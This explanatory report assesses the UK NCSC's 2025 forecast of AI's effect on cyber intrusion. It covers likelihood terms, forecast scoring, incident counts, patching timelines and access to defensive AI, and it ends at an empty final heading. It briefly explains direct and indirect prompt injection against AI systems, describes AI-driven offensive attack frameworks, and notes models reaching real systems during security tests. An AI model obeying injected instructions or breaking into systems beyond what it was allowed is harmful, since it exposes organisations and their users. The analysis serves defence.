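# The UK National Cyber Security Centre's 2025 forecast of AI's impact on the cyber threat to 2027

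## What the NCSC forecast in May 2025

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, is the UK's technical authority on cyber security. On 7 May 2025 it published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (the 2025 assessment), a short forecast of how artificial intelligence would change the threat from hackers over roughly the next two years. It predicted more frequent and more intense intrusions, meaning unauthorised access to computer systems or networks. It also expected attackers to exploit software flaws faster, and a divide to open between systems that keep pace with the threat and a large proportion that do not. The NCSC thought it unlikely that anyone would develop fully automated advanced attacks in that period. It had published its first such forecast in January 2024, and in November 2026 it published a third, *Artificial intelligence and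 cyber intrusion* (the 2026 assessment), which looks ahead to 2028.

NCSC Assessment, the team that wrote the forecast, draws on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic material and open sources. The public text gives only the team's conclusions, without citations for the evidence, so nobody outside government can tell how much of a given judgement rests on secret reporting and how much on published research.

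Pat McFadden, the Cabinet Office minister (formally Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster), launched the assessment at CYBERUK, the NCSC's annual conference, in Manchester. He opened with the serious cyber incidents that Marks & Spencer, the Co-op and Harrods had suffered in the preceding weeks. In his speech, *Cyber is a poster child for growth*, McFadden (2025) said the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment" which showed that AI "is going to increase" the frequency and intensity of attacks. This was slightly stronger than the analysts' own wording, "almost certainly". The difference was larger in the press release, *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'*, where the NCSC said AI developers would "almost certainly" put speed ahead of security. The analysts had written only that "there is a risk" of this. The assessment is therefore a better source for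 the forecast than the speech or the press release.

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in a system, and an *exploit* is the code or method that takes advantage of it. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that has no fix yet, often because the maker does not know about it. Once the maker issues a fix, it becomes a *known vulnerability*, which remains dangerous on every machine whose owner has not installed the update. *Critical national infrastructure* covers the systems that essential services depend on, such as power, water, hospitals and finance. Under the official definition, which the National Protective Security Authority reproduces on its *Contact Us* page, infrastructure is critical if its loss or compromise could do major harm to essential services, or significantly affect national security, defence or the functioning of the state.

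### The probability yardstick

"Almost certainly" and "unlikely" have fixed meanings in UK intelligence writing. They come from a scale kept by the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), a post created in 2005. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, to which PHIA belongs, puts the profession at more than 1,700 analysts across government. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the seven bands:

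| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to under 100% |

Analysts write the words rather than the numbers because most of their judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look more precise than it is. Defence Intelligence (2023), the Ministry of Defence organisation that developed the yardstick in the early 2000s, explained that the bands have gaps between them because a continuous scale would give a false impression of accuracy.

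Two of the bands are easy to misread. "Unlikely" means roughly a 30% chance, so an event described this way is far from impossible. "Realistic possibility" is vague in everyday English, but here it means a chance just under 50%.

The UK government guidance also describes a separate rating of analytical confidence (high, moderate or low), which indicates how sound the basis for a probability is and how easily that probability might change. The NCSC did not attach these ratings to its 2025 judgements. The omission matters because the rating partly reflects how volatile a subject is, and AI changes faster than most subjects.

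### The judgements

The NCSC's assessment opens with six key judgements and supports them with a longer set in the body. The table paraphrases all six and the main supporting judgements, with the NCSC's own likelihood term for each. The third key judgement contains two separate forecasts.

| Level | Judgement | NCSC's term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key 1 | AI keeps making elements of intrusion more effective and efficient, so threats grow more frequent and intense | almost certainly | 95% to under 100% |
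| Key 2 | A digital divide separates systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats from a large proportion that are more vulnerable | almost certainly | 95% to under 100% |
| Key 3 | Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, *assuming mitigations lag or do not change* | realistic possibility | 40% to under 50% |
| Key 3 | Keeping pace with frontier AI is critical to cyber resilience for the coming decade | almost certainly | 95% to under 100% |
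| Key 4 | AI-enabled tools spread, and a wider range of state and non-state actors gains access to intrusion capability | highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Key 5 | The growing use of AI across UK technology, particularly in critical national infrastructure, gives attackers more to attack | almost certainly | 95% to under 100% |
| Key 6 | Insufficient cyber security gives capable state-linked actors and criminals more opportunity to misuse AI | almost certainly | 95% to under 100% |
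| Supporting | The volume and impact of intrusions rise, through better versions of existing methods | highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Supporting | The most significant development comes from AI-assisted vulnerability research and exploit development | highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Supporting | AI further shortens the time between disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation, already down to days | almost certainly | 95% to under 100% |
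| Supporting | This contributes to a greater threat to critical national infrastructure or its supply chains | highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Supporting | AI improves the discovery and exploitation of zero-days by skilled actors | highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Supporting | Access to AI for cyber defence becomes universal by 2027 | remote chance | above 0% to 5% |
| Supporting | Someone develops fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks | unlikely | 25% to 35% |
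| Supporting | Skilled attackers experiment with automating parts of an attack | almost certainly | 95% to under 100% |
| Supporting | Skilled attackers use AI-enabled automation to evade detection and work at scale by 2027 | highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Supporting | Companies that sell intrusion tools build AI into their products | almost certainly | 95% to under 100% |
| Supporting | Criminal use of AI increases by 2027 | highly likely | 80% to 90% |
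| Supporting | Capable open-source models make it easier to build similar models and tools | likely | 55% to 75% |

The NCSC expected only highly capable states, with money, good training data and expertise, to get the full benefit of AI in advanced cyber operations in the near term. Most other groups would use or repurpose commercial and open-source models. Skilled criminals would try to bypass the safeguards on those models and sell the result "as a service" to novices, who would improve from a low base. The NCSC judged full automation of advanced attacks "unlikely" because skilled people would still need to be involved.

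The wording on likelihood is not always consistent. In the first key judgement, the NCSC applies "almost certainly" to the efficiency gain and presents the rise in frequency and intensity as a consequence. In the body, it calls a rise in the volume and impact of intrusions only "highly likely", which is probably the better guide to what the analysts thought about the number of attacks. It also applies "almost certainly" to the growing importance of cyber security "at scale" in the key judgements, but "likely" in a later heading.

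The forecast about critical systems is also conditional. It applies only if mitigations lag or do not change, so anyone scoring it has to establish first how defences changed. If defenders kept pace, the forecast is void and should not be counted as wrong. The NCSC did not expect all defenders to keep pace, since it saw only a remote chance of universal access to defensive AI, but operators of critical systems could in principle do so while others fell behind.

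The NCSC's forecast covered only intrusion and left out influence operations and other AI-enabled threats. It also warned that "technical surprise is likely", which means a probability of 55% to 75% on the yardstick. Taken literally, the analysts thought it more likely than not that the technology would do something they had not foreseen, though they did not specify what would count as a surprise.

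The NCSC did not fix an end date either. The assessment uses both "to 2027" and "by 2027". Read strictly, "by 2027" means by the end of 2026. The press release uses "over the next two years", which points to May 2027, and a generous reading of "to 2027" extends to 31 December 2027. The difference hardly matters for the judgements about gradual trends, but it could decide the result for the one about fully automated attacks, since a first case in autumn 2027 would count only on the last reading.

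### What changed from the 2024 assessment

The NCSC published its first forecast, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (the 2024 assessment), on 24 January 2024. Its main table showed how much "uplift", or added capability, AI would give three classes of attacker at five stages of an attack over two years. The grades, from lowest to highest, were minimal uplift, moderate uplift, uplift and significant uplift.

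| Stage | Highly capable states | Capable states, firms selling to states, organised crime | Less-skilled hackers-for-hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance (researching the target) | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Social engineering, phishing, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Tools (malware, exploits) | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
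| Lateral movement (from one machine to others inside a network) | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Exfiltration (taking data out) | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The highest grade in the table went to the least skilled attackers, for social engineering. This means manipulating someone into an action or a disclosure that helps the attacker, as phishing emails do. Generative AI could already write convincing lures without the spelling and translation mistakes that used to give them away. The NCSC expected malware, exploits and lateral movement to still require human expertise, with any limited gain going to groups that were already capable. The most capable states were a possible exception, because the NCSC saw a realistic possibility that they had enough malware to train a model that could produce code that evades security filters.

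The publicity for the 2024 assessment was mostly about ransomware, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment. In the NCSC press release, Lindy Cameron, then the chief executive, described AI's use in attacks as "evolutionary not revolutionary".

The NCSC stated that its forecast assumed "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI" during the period. The glossary defines transformative AI as an advanced system with a transformative impact on society, and gives artificial general intelligence as an example. The NCSC advised keeping the assumption under review because a breakthrough could have large consequences for malware and zero-day exploits.

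The May 2025 forecast replaced the assumption with a warning of technical surprise. Its main concern was now vulnerability research and exploit development, an area of limited gains in 2024, which it described as the most likely source of "the most significant AI cyber development". Social engineering appeared only in a list of things attackers already used AI for, and the words "phishing" and "ransomware" did not appear. This change matters for defenders because staff training and better login checks help against a convincing email but do little for a server with an unpatched flaw.

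The NCSC also became more confident that AI would make it harder to install fixes before attackers exploit a vulnerability. In 2024 it thought this "highly likely", mainly because attackers would find vulnerable devices more quickly. In 2025 it was "almost certain" that AI would further cut the time between a vulnerability's disclosure and its exploitation.

The 2025 forecast covered threats to AI tools and the risks of building them into other systems, both of which the NCSC had explicitly excluded in 2024. It devoted one key judgement to the larger attack surface and most of another to poor security. An organisation that connects a language model to its email, files or industrial equipment gives attackers another way in. They can type hostile instructions to the model themselves (direct prompt injection), or hide them in a document or web page that the model will later read (indirect prompt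 injection). They can also exploit ordinary software flaws in the AI system, or tamper with a component from one of its suppliers. The NCSC wrote that attackers could already use such techniques to get from an AI system into the wider systems around it.

In both years the NCSC expected AI to improve existing methods of attack and not to create new kinds. It left readers to find the changes by comparing the two assessments, although PHIA (2025), in its *Common Analytical Standards*, tells analysts to state how their key judgements agree with, or depart from, those in earlier assessments.

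### Scoring a forecast made in words

Fixed ranges make it possible to mark the forecast with arithmetic. The usual tool is the Brier score. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, define it as the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Take "almost certain" at 95%, the bottom of its range, and "unlikely" at 30%, the middle of its range:

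- "Almost certain" scores (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 if the event happens and (0.95 − 0)² = 0.9025 if it does not.
- "Unlikely" scores (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09 if the event does not happen and (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49 if it does.

For comparison, a forecaster with no skill who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25 (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, 2026).

If a fully automated advanced attack occurs within the period, the NCSC's 30% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.49, about twice as bad as the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. But a forecaster whose 30% is exactly right will get that score three times in ten, and will average 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 over many such forecasts. One event therefore can't distinguish that forecaster from a bad one, though it is some evidence. If a rival had called the same attack "likely", at 65%, its occurrence would favour the rival by 0.65 to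 0.30, or a little over two to one. A failed "almost certain" forecast, at 95%, is far more damaging. The evidence would favour a rival who had said 50% by ten to one (0.50 to 0.05), and the single miss would add as much to the forecaster's total score as 361 hits.

A large sample of forecasts can show how accurate forecasters are, which a single event cannot. Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts that a strategic intelligence unit made between 2005 and 2011. The mean Brier score was 0.074, which is very good, and 94% of the forecasts fell on the right side of even odds. The analysts' main fault was too little confidence. These results may not hold for forecasts about AI, and the 2025 assessment offers only a couple of dozen judgements to score. Many of those would also prove right or wrong together. For example, if AI proves good at finding and exploiting flaws, half the judgements in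 the table will be correct.

It is harder to decide whether a forecast came true. Mandel and Barnes found that about 20% of the numerical forecasts in their material had ambiguous outcomes, typically because the analysts had not defined the event clearly enough. The first key judgement of the 2025 assessment has this weakness. It requires only that AI make "elements" of intrusion more effective, by any amount and for any attacker, so a criminal writing phishing emails faster would be enough. The NCSC judged in the same text that attackers were almost certainly already using AI to enhance their methods, so this part of the forecast had more or less come true when it was published. It will score 0.0025, but that will be almost no evidence of foresight. PHIA asks that judgements be falsifiable and not "tautological or truistic". A threshold would have helped, for instance that the median time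 from disclosure to exploitation would fall below one day by June 2027.

The forecast that fully automated, advanced attacks are "unlikely" is much bolder, but its terms are also loose. The glossary defines neither "advanced" nor "fully automated". Because the NCSC referred to the *development* of such attacks, a working system never used on a real victim might be enough to prove the forecast wrong.

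## Whether cyber attacks became more frequent and more severe

In its 2025 forecast, the NCSC judged that AI would make intrusions more frequent and more intense by improving existing methods, and that it would give more attackers the ability to break in. The forecast on frequency can be checked against the incident figures that the NCSC publishes each autumn for the year to August. So far, these figures do not show the rise the forecast implies.

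### The yearly counts

The NCSC's incident management team receives reports of cyber attacks, decides which ones need its help, and grades those by severity. Incidents in the top three categories are "nationally significant".

| Year to 31 August | Reports received | Incidents needing NCSC support | Nationally significant | Nationally significant, as a share of supported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
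| 2024 | 1,957 | 430 | 89 | 21% |
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 | 48% |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 | 24% |

The NCSC's *Annual Review 2024* (2024) gives the 2024 figures. Infosecurity Magazine (2025) reported the 2025 figures under a headline about a "130% Spike", and Constantin (2026) reported the latest in *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028*. The most severe incidents also increased. The NCSC counted 12 at the top end of its scale in 2024, three times as many as the year before, and 18 "highly significant" ones in 2025. The trade body ADS (2025) said in *UK experiencing four 'nationally significant' cyber attacks every week* that these 18 had the potential to seriously affect essential services.

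The fall from 204 incidents in 2025 to 80 in 2026 is too big to be chance. If incidents were independent of each other, chance would typically make two yearly counts differ by about the square root of their sum. For 204 and 80 that is about 17, but the actual difference is 124. The counts for 2024 and 2026 differ by only 9, against an expected 13, so those two years are statistically indistinguishable and 2025 is the outlier.

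Incidents are not fully independent, since one flaw in a popular product can produce many victims at once. According to CPO Magazine, three vulnerabilities accounted for 29 of the incidents the NCSC handled in the 2025 review year. But even if all 29 were nationally significant, excluding them would leave 175 nationally significant incidents, still more than twice the figure for 2026.

Another possibility is that the NCSC graded incidents differently. Infosecurity Magazine and ADS both compare the 204 directly with the 89, which suggests that the definition did not change between those two years. However, the number of supported incidents hardly changed (430, then 429), so the whole increase came from officials placing more than twice the share of incidents in the top three categories. That share later fell. People outside the NCSC can't tell from the totals whether attacks became more severe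 and then milder, or whether officials read the same categories more broadly in 2025.

The record figure for the 2025 review year is poor evidence for the forecast, because eight months of that year had already passed when the NCSC published it. The NCSC's latest review (2026) covers the first full year after the forecast, from 1 September 2025 to 31 August 2026. Reports rose by 6% in that year, but incidents needing support fell by 21% and nationally significant ones by 61%. Taken at face value, these figures are evidence against the forecast.

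The "130% Spike" is correct, but it is weak evidence that AI was making attacks worse because it does not measure AI's role. Anyone who presented it as confirmation in October 2025 would have had to accept the 61% fall a year later as a refutation.

Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in a lecture at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, that the NCSC had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure and its "supporting ecosystem" in the year to May 2026. This total is hard to compare with the figure of 80 because it covers a different twelve months and, as RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* presents it, apparently includes incidents of any severity. Counts are also a crude measure of intensity. The 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover counts as one incident, though it cost the company about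 £196 million directly and the NCSC thinks it contributed to weak national growth that quarter.

### The rise in autumn 2026

The figures for the 2026 review end on 31 August, and the NCSC's account of the threat changed soon afterwards. On 22 September Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since June, but that attacks had not yet risen comparably. On 3 November Horne warned that Britain could well see an "unprecedented rise" in incidents within months. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had still not seen exploitation increase in line with the surge in discovered flaws.

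Three weeks later, on 24 November, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The announcement was in a blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), by two NCSC technical staff and David Chismon, the centre's chief technology officer for architecture.

These statements are hard to reconcile. The NCSC may have needed several weeks to collect reports from victims and recognise a pattern. AI-assisted attacks may also have risen while the total number of attacks did not, because attackers who used to work by hand switched to AI tools. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) gives no figure for the size of the rise or for the total, so the announcement supports the forecast but does not confirm it.

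The NCSC says organisations in several sectors are reporting incidents resulting from attackers' use of "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that use an AI model to carry out a series of attack steps without a person directing each one. Their developers built them for red teams, the specialists whom organisations pay to attack their own systems to find weaknesses.

Martin reports that, according to the NCSC, the frameworks have several advantages over human attackers who lack them: they work faster, search exhaustively, learn from failed attempts at once and cost little to run at scale. An exposed access key that might have gone unnoticed for years may now take minutes to find. The frameworks' main drawback for the attacker is that they generate so much activity that defenders can detect them easily. The NCSC warned that this may change if future frameworks prioritise stealth.

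This is better evidence for the frequency judgement than anything in the yearly totals, because it explains how attacks could become more frequent. Skilled labour limits how many organisations a human team can attack, and many potential victims are not worth the hours. When an extra attempt takes very little labour, a small firm with a forgotten server becomes worth trying. That should lead to more attacks overall, mostly on badly defended targets, but not necessarily to more incidents serious enough for the NCSC to call nationally significant.

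The reported victims include a major public institution as well as small firms. The NCSC identified a framework called Artex as the one that currently gets the most attention, and Artex was reportedly behind an October 2026 incident that compromised the European Commission. If the reports are right, a widely available tool helped the attackers get in. This is a single case, though, and a skilled team might have done the same without AI.

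There is some sign of a rise outside Britain. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre had its busiest quarter in two years between July and September 2026, with a sharp increase in reported incidents and in financial losses (NCSC NZ, *Cyber security incidents hit highest level in two years*, 2026). But "in two years" means that the agency had a comparable quarter in 2024, before attackers had today's tools.

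### Separating AI's effect from everything else

The NCSC was forecasting what AI would add to the threat. The yearly totals measure something else, which can be written as a sum:

change in incidents = change due to AI + change due to everything else

No official figure exists for how many nationally significant incidents Britain would have had without AI, so the total of 80 in the 2026 review year doesn't show whether AI increased or reduced the number. If there would have been 60 without AI, then AI added 20, even though the total fell by 124. If there would have been 100, then AI reduced the number by 20 by helping defenders.

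Factors other than AI have a large effect on incident counts. Horne attributed about 75% of the infrastructure incidents in his RUSI lecture to states, and states attack more or less often for political reasons. Police also disrupt attackers. In 2024 the National Crime Agency and its partners took control of the infrastructure of LockBit, then the leading ransomware group. The NCSC's own work also lowers the counts when it succeeds. In the 2024 review year it sent organisations 542 individual warnings about incidents affecting them, up from 258, and almost half concerned activity that precedes a ransomware attack. Victims who acted on those warnings could remove the intruders before they did enough damage to put the incident in a higher category.

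AI may have contributed to the fall by improving defence. In 2024 the NCSC said in a press release, *Risk facing UK widely underestimated*, that it expected AI to help defenders more than attackers. In September 2026 Chismon argued that AI would help attackers more in the short term, because autonomous defensive systems were not yet mature enough to rely on. The 2026 annual review takes a middle position, describing a "structural advantage" for defenders that they will realise only with investment and "disciplined adoption". If the NCSC's experts have changed their minds about which side AI helps more, outsiders should be cautious about inferring the answer from three annual totals.

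The NCSC can count only incidents that victims or partners report or that it discovers itself, which adds more uncertainty. Reports fell by 12% in the year when nationally significant incidents more than doubled, then rose by 6% in the year when those incidents fell sharply. The number of reports is therefore a poor guide to the number of serious attacks, and it partly reflects how willing organisations are to report them.

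AI's involvement in an attack is usually invisible. Phishing emails and exploit code look much the same whether a person or a model wrote them. Agentic frameworks are easier to recognise because they are noisy, so the NCSC's evidence probably overrepresents the clumsiest use of AI. A state agency that quietly used a model to plan an intrusion might never appear in that evidence. If attackers make the frameworks stealthier, the number of recorded AI-assisted attacks could fall even as attackers use AI more.

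But the NCSC also wrote that the volume and impact of intrusions were "highly likely" to rise, and most readers would take that to mean total volume and impact. On this reading, the forecast is not on track after its first full year. The figures for September 2026 to August 2027, which the NCSC would normally publish in autumn 2027, will be a much better test because they will include the period of the marked rise. Using the same rough statistics as above, about 120 nationally significant incidents would be a clear increase on 2024, and about 250 would be a clear increase on 2025.

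### Old methods, used faster

The forecast's judgement that AI would improve existing methods rather than create new ones has held up well. Most successful attacks in the 2026 review year still relied on stolen credentials, social engineering or known flaws in internet-facing systems. Constantin reports that in 88% of incidents at large organisations, attackers began by exploiting a public-facing application or remote service, phishing, or misusing a valid account. Even state-linked hackers often got in through known vulnerabilities.

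Attacks in which AI clearly played a part also exploited known weaknesses. The NCSC said of the agentic frameworks that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, in most cases through basic means such as exposed credentials. In its latest review, the NCSC judged that AI is more likely to scale up existing tactics than to find new vulnerabilities, according to AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026).

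This was not a difficult forecast, however. The NCSC had already written in its 2024 review that the vast majority of attacks used well-known techniques against commonly understood weaknesses, so it was predicting the continuation of a long-standing pattern. "Existing methods" is also a very broad category. Hackers have always searched for unknown flaws, so a model that found thousands of them would still count as improving an existing method. The nearest thing to a new kind of attack is prompt injection against AI systems, which the NCSC covered separately as part of the growing attack surface.

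The lack of novelty is not reassuring. Standard good practice can prevent nearly everything the NCSC has seen, but many organisations have not followed it despite years of advice. They avoided the consequences partly because attackers had limited time.

### More attackers with access

The NCSC thought it "highly likely" that AI-enabled tools would give a wider range of state and non-state actors access to intrusion capability. This depends largely on *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. Anyone can download such a model, run it on their own machines and try to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't cut off a criminal's access by closing an account.

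In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models in cyber security by six to seven months. If so, an attacker in mid-October could download roughly the ability that the leading closed models had in March or April. A company that restricts a dangerous model to trusted customers therefore gains about half a year before others can get something similar without permission. The estimate covers what the models can do and doesn't measure how many people use them in attacks.

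The NCSC's November statement partly fills that gap. It attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to the frameworks' wide availability, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers provide access to models over the internet, so some attackers may not have to wait for open-weight models to catch up. The FBI has also warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex.

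The judgement concerns access, so this evidence is probably enough to confirm it. It is less clear that AI has turned many novices into capable intruders. The NCSC said the agents' tools offer nothing a typical attacker couldn't already obtain, which suggests AI has so far mainly made attacks faster and less laborious. The criminals and state-sponsored groups in the FBI's warning include many people who could already break into networks.

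Hacking tools would have spread to some extent without AI. In its 2024 review, the NCSC expected the commercial market for intrusion tools to grow over the following five years, giving less predictable attackers products that need little skill to use. Open-weight models add to that trend and are harder to control, because governments can pressure a company that sells hacking tools but cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

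## Vulnerability discovery, patching and the divide between organisations

The NCSC reasoned that AI speeds up the discovery of software flaws and the writing of exploits, so attackers need less time to exploit a flaw after its disclosure. That interval had already shrunk to days by May 2025. AI also helps defenders, but the NCSC saw only a remote chance that all of them would have it by 2027. It therefore forecast a digital divide, in which a large proportion of systems would almost certainly end up more vulnerable than those that kept pace.

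The last step of the argument is the weakest. Access is not universal if even one organisation lacks it, so we can infer almost nothing about how many defenders will lack access from the remote chance that all of them will have it. To get to "a large proportion", the NCSC needed another premise, presumably that many owners install fixes slowly and will continue to do so. That premise is very plausible, but it was true long before AI.

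The assessment describes a divide between systems, while the NCSC press release describes one between organisations. A bank may run a well-kept website and a forgotten payroll server, and an intruder needs to breach only the server. In a survey of organisations, the bank would fall on the safe side of the divide. Systems are the better unit for judging the forecast, but they are much harder to count than organisations.

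### Finding flaws

The evidence for faster discovery is strong. According to Martin, Horne said in November 2026 that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of the operating system on most servers, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month. He said large technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update, and credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. The kernel's maintainers label bugs as vulnerabilities very liberally, so the Linux figure is a better measure of the work now facing people who install updates than of how many flaws were dangerous.

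In weekly hackathons, staff from nine British government departments used frontier models to scan the departments' public code and produced 407 findings. *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the models traced flaws across the boundaries between services, which traditional scanners can't do. Some findings were already known and covered by other safeguards, but others were zero-days. Running the models cost £13,000, or about £32 per finding, not counting staff time. Since the code was public, an attacker with the same models could have run the same search for about the same cost.

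Project Dromos, the government's wider AI scanning programme, has since reported 1,352 findings in 548 code repositories across 18 departments, about two and a half per repository. One flaw could have let an outsider run malicious code on a government digital service (Chapman, 2026, *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences*). The government says it has fixed every critical flaw and found no evidence that any of the findings had been exploited. It has not published a breakdown by severity, so most of the 1,352 could be minor. In October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) used the phrase "potential cyber vulnerabilities", which is probably the right way to read the total.

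Defenders made all of these discoveries, whereas the NCSC was forecasting what attackers would do. The discoveries are still reasonable evidence about attackers, since a model that can find a flaw for a defender can find it for an attacker, but they do not show that attackers have found as many. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, announced that each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. These findings are a good candidate for the "technical surprise" that the NCSC had called likely.

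### From disclosure to exploitation

The NCSC did not say how it measured the time between disclosure and exploitation, or give a figure more exact than "days". *How Low Can You Go?* (2024), from the Google-owned security firm Mandiant, reported that the average time to exploit a flaw fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 32 days in 2021–22 and five days in 2023. Most of that fall came before language models could have contributed much, so a further fall after 2025 would fit the forecast without showing that AI had caused it.

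On 22 June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned business leaders that AI is "compressing the time" between the discovery of vulnerabilities and their exploitation, according to the summary in *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), published by Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD. This is the judgement of well-informed people, but they give no data to support it.

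The PHP flaws of October 2026 were a good natural test of whether attackers with AI would move faster than fixes. An estimated 70% of websites use PHP, a programming language. On 21 October its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that security researchers had found in audits using OpenAI and Google models (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, 2026). Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would be faster. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites (TechTarget, *PHP2Shell postmortem*, 2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK found no reports of mass exploitation (*PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, 2026).

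Attackers therefore needed at most five days. That is about Mandiant's average for 2023, so it is not evidence of a further fall. The absence of mass attacks is mildly reassuring, though five days is a short time to look for them. The case also shows why large organisations may cope better. The BBC has people who can restrict a website at short notice, whereas a small shop whose site a freelancer built years ago may not know that it uses PHP.

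If an owner installs a fix after *p* days and attackers start exploiting the flaw after *e* days, the system is exposed for *p* − *e* days, or not at all if *p* is smaller. The table compares three hypothetical owners to show who is worse off when exploitation speeds up.

| Owner installs the fix after | Days exposed if attackers need 5 days | Days exposed if attackers need 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0 | 1 |
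| 14 days | 9 | 13 |
| 60 days | 55 | 59 |

Faster exploitation raises the slowest owner's exposure by only 7%. It matters most to the quickest owner, who used to patch before attackers could exploit a flaw and now patches too late. Slow owners are hurt more by the number of flaws. If twice as many serious flaws come out each month, the owner who takes 60 days to patch has twice as much exposure, while an owner who still patches before the attackers are ready has none. A surge in fixes can therefore widen the divide even if attackers get no faster. Owners of systems that the maker no longer supports are even worse off, because they will never receive a fix.

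The middle row reflects Cyber Essentials, the government-backed certificate for basic protections, which has long given organisations 14 days to install critical fixes. Only a small minority of UK businesses hold the certificate, and even they could be exposed for more than a week. The NCSC's latest advice is much stricter. Haigh (2026) wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) later summarised what the NCSC wants from IT teams as exposing less to the internet and patching in hours. This advice reflects how fast the NCSC thinks attackers may soon be, not a measurement of their current speed.

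AI has clearly made flaws easier to find. It has probably also shortened the time attackers take to exploit them, though the public evidence for this is thin. By early November, experts had seen no matching rise in attacks, perhaps because attackers don't need new flaws while so many old ones remain unpatched.

### Who gets the defensive tools

AI companies restrict access to their strongest models for cyber security because the same abilities would also help attackers. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two versions of one model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cyber security and biology. Organisations in cyber security or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. A security company will probably apply, and a bank can hire that company, but a small manufacturer is unlikely to apply or to hire one.

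Access can also depend on nationality, and a government that relies on another country's models for its defences can apparently lose access to them within days. In June 2026 the US government barred all non-American users from Anthropic's most powerful models. Muncaster wrote that the effect on the British hackathons was unclear.

Restricting a model to approved defenders gives them a head start, but a shorter one than before. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests advanced AI models, found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months, so approved defenders have lost two or three months of their head start.

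Open-weight models also complicate the NCSC's judgement that there is only a "remote chance" of universal access to defensive AI. A charity with a suitable computer can download one and use it to check its own code. In that literal sense, access is already much wider than the NCSC seems to have expected, and by the end of 2027 someone could argue that it was universal. In practice, organisations are short of people to act on the results. The hackathon teams found that models produced candidate flaws faster than humans could check them, and that human expertise still separated good results from poor ones. At £32 a finding, the models cost much less than the engineer who decides which findings are real, writes the fix and makes sure it doesn't break anything. Organisations that lack such engineers were behind before AI, and a long list of possible flaws will not help them much.

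The government is trying to bring defensive AI to more organisations. It has put £24 million into extending its own scanning programme. The NCSC also plans a £70 million National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre, which will use AI to look for vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure and the wider economy. A further £60 million will pay for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of AI agents that detect and block attacks. These schemes could narrow the divide because an outside body would do some of the work for organisations that can't do it themselves. But they had hardly begun by December 2026, and someone still has to act on a warning about a flaw. Constantin reports that the NCSC's Early Warning service alerted 8,500 organisations to suspected compromises in the latest review year. The number that responded in time would be more informative.

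### Whether the divide is widening

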